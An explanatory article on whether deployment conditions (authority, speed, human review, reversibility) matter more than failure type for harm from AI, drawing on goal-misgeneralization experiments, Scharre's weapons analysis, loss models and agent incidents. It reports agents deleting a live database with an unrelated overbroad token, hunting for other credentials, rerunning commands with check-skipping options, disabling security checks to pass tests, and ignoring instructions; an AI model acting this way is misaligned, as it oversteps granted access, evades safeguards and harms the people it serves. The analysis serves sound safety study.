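# How authority, speed, human checks and reversibility shape the harm done by incompetent AI

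## Two ways an AI system can fail, and the dispute over which is worse

Developers build most modern AI systems with machine learning. They train a large mathematical model by having a program adjust it until it does well on examples or in practice runs, rather than writing rules for the task themselves. Once in use, the system encounters situations that were not in its training, and it sometimes handles them badly. AI safety researchers study how such failures arise and how much harm they do. Alignment, a branch of AI safety research, is the study of whether a system's behaviour serves the goals its designers intended.

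An AI system can fail in a new situation because its skill does not carry over, so it blunders, freezes or acts at random. This is called capability failure, or capability misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, the skill does carry over, but the system uses it for a goal its designers did not intend. Alignment researchers have usually treated capability failure as the milder of the two, reasoning that a system without skill can only have accidents. Others argue that the harm depends less on the kind of failure than on what the system is allowed to do, how fast it acts, whether a person checks it, and whether anyone can undo what it did.

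The question has become more pressing because AI systems increasingly act as well as answer. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running code, sending messages or moving money. In a tool call, the model typically writes a request naming the tool and what to do with it, ordinary software executes the request, and the model continues from the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes how a hallucination (a false statement that a language model presents as fact) can turn into an incorrect tool call and then affect later steps.

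An agent's action authority is everything its permissions, credentials and equipment allow it to change, whatever its instructions are. An agent whose job is to tidy one folder, but whose password opens the whole company drive, has authority over the whole drive. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists roles and permissions that exceed what the agent's job requires as a separate risk.

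### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

The distinction predates today's agents. Mikulik (2019) was among the first to draw it explicitly, in *2-D Robustness*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward.

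Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a simple video game that generates a new level each time. The player starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

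The researchers rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but in the training levels going right earned the same points and was apparently easier to learn. In a further experiment they made the end wall passable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. In this case, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for it far more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

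For comparison, Langosco and colleagues showed a capability failure in the same game in their conference slides. They changed the contrast of the picture, which corrupted the agent's observations. In the paper, they counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides a closer comparison because it describes one agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to move around obstacles in a three-dimensional world and visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. It received a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training it was often accompanied by an expert, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers flipped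 the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they kept its view normal but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and repeatedly received negative rewards. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong.

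To tell the two failures apart in less obvious cases, Shah and colleagues proposed that a system is capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning may mean better instructions or a little extra training. If a small adjustment would get the agent to visit the spheres correctly beside an anti-expert, it already had the necessary skill, and the fault lay in its goal. If it had to learn the task almost from scratch, the failure was one of capability. They called the definition provisional. It does not involve inner desires, since a "goal" in their sense is only a task that the system's behaviour can be seen as performing well.

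Langosco and colleagues offered a more mathematical test, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that a system traces through its environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the system is a "device" that follows a fixed rule from observation to action, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The researchers tried this on a small grid with artificial paths built to imitate each failure. Paths that took the shortest way to the goal's old position were classified as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For paths that imitated a memorised route and wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation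 soon becomes intractable in larger environments, as they acknowledged, and failures in real deployments are much harder to classify than paths on a grid.

These experiments establish what the terms mean, but they are poor evidence about how often the AI models of late 2026 fail in either way. Most of the systems were small game-playing programs, and Shah and colleagues noted that they had designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization.

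### Why a wrong goal looked worse

Langosco and colleagues briefly ranked the two failures in their introduction. They wrote that capability failures carry only the risk of "accidents due to incompetence", while goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous" because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. They offered this tentative ranking as a reason to study the problem, and none of their experiments measured danger.

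They based the phrase about arbitrarily bad states on a theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). The theorem concerns a human who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The robot gains nothing from the features its objective omits, so it keeps moving resources away from them. In one worked example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement. The designer's overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. More generally, the robot will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, however low, provided that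 the neglected features can fall far enough and that no endless series of ever more extreme states would keep utility above that level.

The result is solid, but it holds only if the objective stays fixed and the robot optimises it indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the human can end up better off by revising the objective at regular intervals, so the "arbitrarily bad" outcome depends on nobody stepping in. The theorem also concerns an objective that somebody wrote down incompletely, whereas the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and learned a different goal anyway. It seems reasonable to apply the lesson to such agents, since a powerful optimiser with a wrong goal is dangerous however it acquired the goal, but the theorem does not show that any trained system optimises so relentlessly.

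The sphere experiment supports the ranking more directly. According to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing or acting at random in that world would usually earn a reward of 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert earned a large negative reward. Scoring that low takes skill, because the agent has to keep finding the worst spheres in the worst order.

How bad a failure can be is only half of what matters for risk, though. The other half is how often it happens, and there Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a conclusion that cuts against the usual emphasis on wrong goals. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

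error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. The researchers measured incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, from 0 (every mistake is consistent) to 1 (no mistake is). On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions but possibly less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

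That evidence concerns the character of errors, which does not map neatly onto the two failure types. A model can be consistently wrong because it never learned a fact, which is bias without any wrong goal. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also well behind the current ones. Hägele and colleagues allowed that where developers specify the training objective badly, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Still, if accidents are going to be the common failure, that is little reassurance, and it matters what makes an accident large or small.

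### The opposing claim

The most careful version of the opposing claim is that, across real deployments, authority, speed, checkpoints and reversibility explain more of the variation in harm than the type of failure does. A checkpoint requires a person or a rule to approve an action before it takes effect. Reversibility is how fully someone can restore the state that existed before the action.

The claim is that, across many incidents, facts about the deployment predict the damage better than whether the system was incompetent or had a wrong goal. Those facts are what the system had access to, how fast it was acting, who was checking it and whether there were backups. A wrong goal could still be worse than incompetence when all these conditions are equal, and the single worst disaster could still come from a wrong goal.

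The sphere experiment refutes the much stronger claim that the type of failure is irrelevant once the conditions are known. The agent, its world and its powers were the same in both tests, but the failure with the wrong goal had a far worse result.

Other examples from Shah and colleagues show how much the outcome can vary when the type of failure stays the same. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of sums that each had two unknown quantities. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question first. This is goal misgeneralization by their definition, but it led only to an unnecessary question because Gopher could do nothing except ask and answer. At the other extreme, they imagined a programming system with internet access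 whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code, and which hacks into financial systems to steal billions for bribes. They called the details of this story quite implausible. The imagined system has far more authority than Gopher but is also far more skilled, so the comparison cannot show whether authority or skill explains the difference in outcome.

Their tree-chopping experiment better isolates a single condition, whether the environment can recover. An agent earned reward for felling trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. It became good at chopping before it learned restraint, and usually cleared the whole area. In the main version, trees always had a tiny chance of growing back, and eventually both the trees and the agent's reward recovered. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct, and the loss was permanent.

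For deployed systems, the support so far is mostly expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds. They listed misalignment and lack of capability as separate risks, but observed that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. One respondent recalled a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database. The respondent thought this might cost a small company thousands of dollars, but would cause "mayhem" if the table held an aviation authority's passenger records. (The respondent classed the deletion as an AI pursuing its own goal, though many engineers would call it a mistake.) Similarly, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates the severity of agent failures by the scope of the possible harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the time,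 and the chance of detecting the failure before it does harm. The criteria do not include whether the agent was incompetent or had a wrong goal. The ratings are illustrative judgements, so they show how specialists think about severity but do not measure it.

The claim also depends on how much deployments differ. If every agent had the same permissions and supervision, those conditions could not explain any of the variation in harm, and the type of failure might explain much of it. In practice, some systems only draft text while others can delete databases, which makes the claim plausible.

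Its most serious difficulty is that the conditions may not stay fixed. Langosco and colleagues worried that a highly advanced system with a wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down, and the hacker in the story waits until its overseers will not notice. A merely incompetent system might disable a safeguard by accident, but it has no reason to seek one out. When a wrong goal leads a system to widen its own access or evade its checks, part of the harm that would be blamed on weak checkpoints is really due to the type of failure.

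## How one error turns into a given amount of damage

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives one of the clearest accounts of how deployment conditions determine damage. It is about weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. Scharre, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, wrote it for defence professionals. He left legal and moral questions aside and assumed that the weapon works properly under most conditions, to focus on what happens when it does not.

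Scharre defines a failure as any loss of effective control, meaning the system no longer behaves as its operator intended. He lists causes including software bugs, hacking, human error and changes in the surroundings. His definition covers both an incompetent system and one that skilfully pursues a wrong goal, so his analysis applies even when no one knows which has occurred.

Scharre divides the risk into the probability of a failure and its consequences. The consequences depend on what he calls damage potential, the damage a failing system could do before a person corrects it. One main part of this is the system's inherent hazard, or how bad it is if the system does its task wrongly. A faulty self-driving car can do more harm than a faulty toaster, and the same car is more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. The other main part is the stopping time, from the first wrong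 action until someone halts or corrects the system. For weapons, he also counts the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can cover.

### How human control changes the stopping time

Scharre distinguishes three types of control. In semi-autonomous operation, with a human "in the loop", the machine performs one task and then waits for approval. The person may notice a failure only after it has happened, but the pause gives them a chance to prevent the next one, so they can stop the machine after as little as a single action.

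With a human "on the loop", the machine keeps going unless someone steps in. The time needed to stop it includes any communication delay and the time the person takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. An attentive person can stop a slow self-driving car that has a brake and a steering wheel. Scharre considers the same controls "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic, especially if the person is not paying attention.

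When a human is "out of the loop", nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time, so a failure lasts until the machine finishes its task or runs out of fuel or ammunition. A household thermostat works this way while the residents are out, so they discover any fault only when they come home. If they can check and adjust it from a phone, it counts as a supervised system while they are watching.

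Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons with the same sensor and targeting software, and supposes that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It could hit a wrong target only if one were in its narrow field of view during that time, and the operator can stop firing after one mistake. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, looking for a radar to dive into. It is more likely to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air, but each one can hit only one target.

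The other two weapons are imaginary drones that carry several missiles. One must send each target to a person for approval, so the damage from the fault is about as limited as with the HARM. The other needs no approval and can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. The comparison is a thought experiment, so it doesn't measure actual damage, but it isolates the effect of the conditions by keeping the fault the same in all four cases.

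People can also see a failure without being able to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents with AI systems. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand control back to a person failed, and in 25 of those the agent carried on although the user had objected. People notice and report some incidents far more readily than others, so these proportions are a poor guide to agents in general.

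### A simple model of the loss

Scharre's reasoning translates into a short formula. The formula and its figures are this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted them to real incidents. It applies to a fault that persists until someone stops it, such as an agent that has misread a column in a spreadsheet and therefore gets every payment wrong. The unrecovered loss is

D = (1 − v) × min(A, r × T × l)

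where r is the number of actions per minute, T is the stopping time in minutes, and l is the loss from each wrong action. Multiplying these gives the loss if nothing else limits it. A is the most the agent can reach, however long it runs, and "min" selects the smaller of the two amounts. Finally, v is the share of the loss that someone can restore afterwards.

Suppose the agent makes 10 wrong payments a minute, each for $1,000, and a person stops it after 30 minutes. By then it has made 300 wrong payments, worth $300,000, well within the $1 million account it can draw on. The bank recovers 80% of the money, so the company loses $60,000. If the bank could recover nothing, the company would lose the full $300,000.

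Now suppose that a reviewer has to approve every payment, catches each wrong one with probability c = 0.5, and halts the agent at the first catch. The chance that exactly k wrong payments get through is (1 − c)^k × c, and the average of k is (1 − c)/c, which is 1 when c = 0.5. So even a reviewer who misses half of the wrong payments reduces the average unrecovered loss from $60,000 to $200.

| Case | Wrong payments that take effect | Loss before recovery | Unrecovered loss |
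|---|---|---|---|
| No review, stopped after 30 minutes | 300 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, with nothing recoverable | 300 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| No review, stopped after 15 minutes | 150 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| No review, account holds only $50,000 | 50 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Every payment reviewed, half the errors caught | 1 on average | $1,000 | $200 |

The account limit matters only if the fault runs long enough to reach it, which takes 100 minutes in this example. If the fault starts in the evening and nobody looks until morning, the agent will have emptied the account by then. Cutting the stopping time from eight hours to four would not reduce the loss, but a smaller account or better recovery would.

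### Fewer faults or smaller ones

A developer could instead try to make the fault rarer. If the fault starts four times a year, the unreviewed agent loses $240,000 a year on average. Halving the number of faults reduces this to $120,000, but each remaining fault still costs $60,000. Reviewing every payment reduces the yearly loss to $800. To match that through prevention alone, the developer would have to make the fault 300 times rarer.

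A 300-fold reduction in unreliability would be difficult. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about their tests of AI agents, expect each tenfold reduction to be about as hard as the one before, and a 300-fold reduction would take about two and a half of them. The formula leaves out the time that review takes, though. At 10 payments a minute, the reviewer has six seconds for each one, so in practice the company would have to slow the agent down or check less carefully.

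The advantage of review also depends on the fault being persistent. Many errors are isolated slips, where the agent gets one action wrong and the next one right. For these, the average loss per minute is

r × p × (1 − c) × l × (1 − v)

where p is the share of actions that are wrong and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches beforehand. If 1% of payments are wrong and the other figures stay the same, the company loses $20 a minute without review and $10 with it. Here a reviewer who catches half the errors is worth exactly as much as an agent that makes half as many. The stopping time does not appear at all, because each slip is over as soon as it has happened. It would take 50 hours of unreviewed slips to lose as much as the persistent fault loses in half an hour.

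If an agent repeats the same job, a consistent error (which Hägele and colleagues call bias) will act like the persistent fault, and scattered errors will act like slips. In their tests, errors became more scattered as tasks got longer. If the same happens at work, the agent's own error rate may matter about as much as the conditions around it in many ordinary cases. That would count somewhat against the idea that conditions explain most of the harm.

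Others have built similar models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows from the way banks estimate losses on loans. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money that the action can reach. Severity falls with the chance that someone detects the problem in time and can then repair it. The probability of at least one harmful action rises with the number of steps before a review. At a risk of 0.1% per step, it is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. (The paper describes this growth as faster than linear, but its own formula makes it slightly slower.)

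*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits the human response to a failure into three probabilities and multiplies them: the chance that someone detects the failure, the chance that someone then intervenes in time, and the chance that a timely intervention contains it. Even perfect detection therefore prevents no loss if nobody can intervene in time. If the three chances are 90%, 50% and 80%, monitoring prevents only 36% of the expected loss.

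### Where the model breaks down

The $200 figure holds only if the reviewer has a separate chance of catching each error. But a persistent fault tends to produce errors that look alike, and a reviewer who accepts the first may accept them all. Suppose the reviewer always recognises half of the possible faults and never recognises the rest. The catch rate is still half, but the average loss per fault rises to $30,000 because half of the faults run unnoticed for the full 30 minutes. In that case, reviewing every payment reduces losses no more than halving the number of faults would.

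Scharre recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The system needed human approval to fire, but the operator accepted the identification, and the missile killed the crew. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so the same mistake could well have happened again. Human approval failed to prevent the error, but people could still halt the system, and the Army put its Patriots on standby. Scharre argues that a version nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft.

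A second AI system checking the first may have the same weakness. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn engineers against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components unless there is evidence that they fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. *R-BED* adds that a monitoring policy can reduce the average loss without improving the worst case, in which many failures with a common cause arrive at once and exhaust the people responding.

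The model also assumes that every wrong action does the same amount of harm. Deleting one backup does little harm while another exists, but deleting the last one may mean losing everything. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should decline to act, points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. The loss can then grow much faster than the number of errors. It can also grow more slowly, since deleting the same file a second time does no further harm. If the first action does most of the damage, a short stopping time helps very little, and only a check before that action would prevent the damage.

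Finally, the formulas treat r, T, A, c and v as independent of why the system failed. This would be wrong for a system that hides its errors from the reviewer or acquires more access to pursue its goal.

### Rate and severity in safety engineering

Engineers in dangerous industries already measure how often a system fails separately from how bad the failure is. Aviation regulators classify failures from minor to catastrophic and require the worst to be the rarest, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Risk assessments for nuclear plants estimate how often accidents would happen, as well as the radiation doses and economic losses they would cause.

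*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to AI agents. Its example is two file-management agents that have the same accuracy score, because both complete 80% of their tasks, but do different amounts of damage when they fail. The first misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, which takes seconds to fix. The second permanently deletes shared documents, and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to reconstruct.

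They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the score on each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.
- Robustness is how much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
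- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks set rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how little harm results when it does.

Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The score's two factors are the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity in those tasks. The overall reliability average excludes this score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have an excellent average.

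The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark involved web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The 26 tasks from τ-bench simulated airline customer service, where agents could change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

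Accuracy improved much faster than reliability over the two years. Agents coped well with failing tools but often made mistakes when a request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at identifying which of their answers were wrong. This affects how long it takes to stop an error, because an agent that cannot identify its doubtful actions cannot direct a reviewer to them.

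Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. Agents that broke rules about equally often could still differ in how severe their violations were. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online scoreboard for these tests, the agents in fifth and sixth place both broke a rule in about 4% of tasks. The average severity of those violations was 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other, on a scale where 0.25 is low, 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Both agents have a safety score of 0.98 because severity is multiplied by the violation rate, which is so small that the difference in severity barely affects the score.

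The severity scale is a weak point because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low one, whereas deleting a company's database can easily do thousands of times as much damage as misfiling a document. Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A scale with three steps cannot capture that. The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge the violations, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

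Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how it is used. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect directly. Their experiments did not test this. Within each benchmark, every agent worked with the same kind of tools, and the researchers left out repair time because they regarded it as a property of the infrastructure around the agent. The scores therefore describe what an agent tends to get wrong in a fixed setting, and a company that gave the same agent wider permissions could suffer far larger losses even though the agent's scores stayed the same.

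## Action authority: what a failing system is able to change

For the agent making payments, the limit A in the loss formula was simply the balance of one account. Most agents can affect many things at once, and their authority comes from several sources:

- Tools determine the kinds of action available. An agent with no way to send email cannot send a wrong one. Many coding agents have a command line, which can start almost any program on the computer, so a list of their tools gives little idea of the limits.
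- Permissions restrict what a tool may do, for example by letting the agent read a folder but not change it.
- Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, open other systems. A token is a string of characters that usually works for whoever presents it.
- Spending limits determine how much money the agent can commit.
- Equipment matters when a system acts physically. The drones in Scharre's comparison could attack only as many wrong targets as they had missiles.

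### Authority granted and authority reachable

The people who set up an agent usually know which tools and permissions they gave it, but they are less likely to know every credential it can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a case where the agent hit a login error partway through a task. Without asking, it searched the computer's settings and configuration files for other tokens, which might have belonged to different jobs. In another incident, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.

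An agent's authority depends partly on its competence, because finding and using a spare credential takes some skill. A capable agent can therefore reach more than a clumsy one on the same computer. An agent that can find and use a forgotten password, but misjudges what it opens, is much more dangerous than one that fails at everything.

The harm a misjudgement does also depends on whether the agent can act on it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a coding agent that relied on an eight-day-old notes file and wrongly concluded that a live website's login system was broken. It proposed deleting working code to rebuild features that already existed. Because this remained a plan, little was lost beyond the time needed to reject it. If the agent had been allowed to change the live site without asking, the same misjudgement could have taken the site down.

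Read access can also lead to harm if the agent can send data out. In one reported incident, an agent investigating a failed web request searched the developer's computer, took credentials from a configuration file and put them into a new request. The credentials ended up in an outside service's logs.

### Severity in 547 coding incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas studied what goes wrong when people use coding agents for everyday work, with no attacker involved. They collected 16,586 issues, which are public problem reports, from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 failures.

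They graded each failure on a five-point scale that combines the damage with the effort of repairing it:

1. Negligible: trivial matters of style.
2. Low: changes that make the code harder to maintain.
3. Medium: silent deterioration, such as disabling security checks to get past a failing test.
4. High: severe damage that people can repair with extensive manual work.
5. Critical: immediate, irreversible harm, such as deleting 3,000 lines of working code.

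They rated 176 of the 547 incidents high and 150 critical, together nearly 60%. The agent destroyed data, code or system files without authorisation in 134 incidents and got around an explicit access restriction in 100. Users reported data loss in 170.

Severity varied with the task. High or critical failures made up 65.1% of failures in bug fixing and 68.4% in setup and configuration, but less than half in documentation and optimisation (making code run faster). Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy".

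The paper's data support only a weaker claim, that bug fixing and setup together accounted for over 65% of all reported incidents (a separate figure from the severity shares). That share may partly reflect how often people use agents for these tasks. GitHub issues record failures but not the many tasks that went well, so nobody can calculate from them how often a given task fails. If developers request ten bug fixes for every page of documentation, bug fixing will produce ten times as many incidents even when both are equally risky. The paper acknowledges this limitation and describes the task figures as concentrations among reported incidents, not estimates of comparative risk.

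The severity shares avoid that problem because they compare failures only with others of the same kind. They still depend on who files a report, and someone who has lost three weeks of work has more reason to file one than someone with a badly worded comment. The milder tasks also had few incidents, with 46 for documentation and only 18 for optimisation, so regrading one optimisation incident would move its share by more than five percentage points.

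Part of the link also comes from the scale itself, because its top grade requires irreversible harm. An agent that cannot change anything will rarely cause such harm, so tasks that alter files and servers are likely to receive more of the top grades.

The type of task is also a poor measure of authority. Documentation and optimisation both involve changing files, and a developer may well use the same agent with the same permissions for all four tasks. If so, the comparison shows how much damage agents do when their work leads them towards fragile parts of a system, which is related to authority but not the same. A direct test would give one agent the same tasks under different permissions and compare the losses. The study does show that severe damage is common among the failures people report, and that much of it comes from agents changing things they were not authorised to change.

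### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It did so with one command, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account, as the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

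The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before they go live. It found a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files.

To do so, the agent needed access to Railway's API, which programs use to send commands to Railway. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, nobody at the company knew that it also allowed every other operation in the account, including deleting live data.

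The agent then sent the delete command, and Railway's API carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent said it had wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though this one fits the sequence of actions.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

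Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so the loss it describes turned out to be temporary. On Sunday he announced that Railway had restored the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive confirmed the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, and that the agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. He wrote that PocketOS had all its data back.

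Crane wrote that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the set-up process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. They agree that the token in this case allowed far more than managing domains.

A token limited to staging would have confined the same misjudgement to test data. But somebody managing the live site's domains needs a token that works on the live site. To make that token safe, Railway would also have to limit the operations it allows, as Crane demanded.

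### Why instructions are a weak limit

The deletion happened even though Crane had written safety rules for the project and Cursor's own instructions to the model prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Ignoring an explicit instruction was also the most common failure in Al Hasan and Biswas's data, accounting for 221 of the 547 incidents. In one, a developer told an agent to add code without modifying any existing code, but the agent edited a configuration file and the system failed to start. Removing the permission a harmful action depends on makes the action impossible by that route, while an instruction only makes it less likely.

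Using a better model has a similar limitation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in over a hundred coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes. It was more consistently cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor. But in a separate test with desktop tasks that the researchers had made impossible, it worked around obstacles without permission more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged this. The PocketOS deletion cannot show how often such a model fails, but it shows how much a single failure can destroy when the agent can access an all-purpose token.

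Permission limits can work even when no one knows why an agent is attempting a dangerous action. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do so: it is overeager to help, it misunderstands what the action will affect, an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action prevents the harm in all four cases, unless the agent finds another way to do the same thing.

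### Harm from ordinary instructions

PocketOS might have been a freak accident, so it is useful to know how easily ordinary requests lead to harm. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing. They began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A language model suggested harms that could plausibly happen during each task and slightly reworded the instruction to make them more likely, which produced 361 starting points. Other models checked that each instruction still sounded like a realistic, innocent request with a safe interpretation.

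An agent then carried out the instruction. If the agent did no harm, a model reworded the instruction based on what the agent had done, and the agent tried again, up to ten times. The table shows the results when GPT-5 did the rewording.

| Agent | Harm found, operating-system tasks | Harm found, tasks across several applications | High or critical harm, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% | 10.1% and 9.3% |
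| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% | 13.2% and 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% | 15.0% and 15.3% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. They tested Opus, which was more expensive, on a random sample of 60 starting points in each group, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

These percentages measure how often a persistent search finds a wording that leads to harm, so they greatly overstate how often a typical request does. A language model judged the outcomes, and when three researchers reviewed a selection of the cases it flagged, they confirmed 79.5%. The rates were lower in a second experiment, in which the researchers gave 117 confirmed wordings to seven other agents without further revision. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings led to harm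 at least once in three runs. These rates also come from a selected set, since each wording had already caused harm with Haiku or Opus.

Many of the harms involved an agent doing something broader than the task required. Vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much. In another case, the user wanted a restricted account for remote access to a computer, and the agent turned on password login for the entire machine, which made every account easier to attack. The task required changing only one account's settings, but the agent had permission to change everyone's. Narrower permissions would have prevented that error, but Jones and colleagues did not vary the permissions, so they cannot say how much of the harm such limits would prevent overall.

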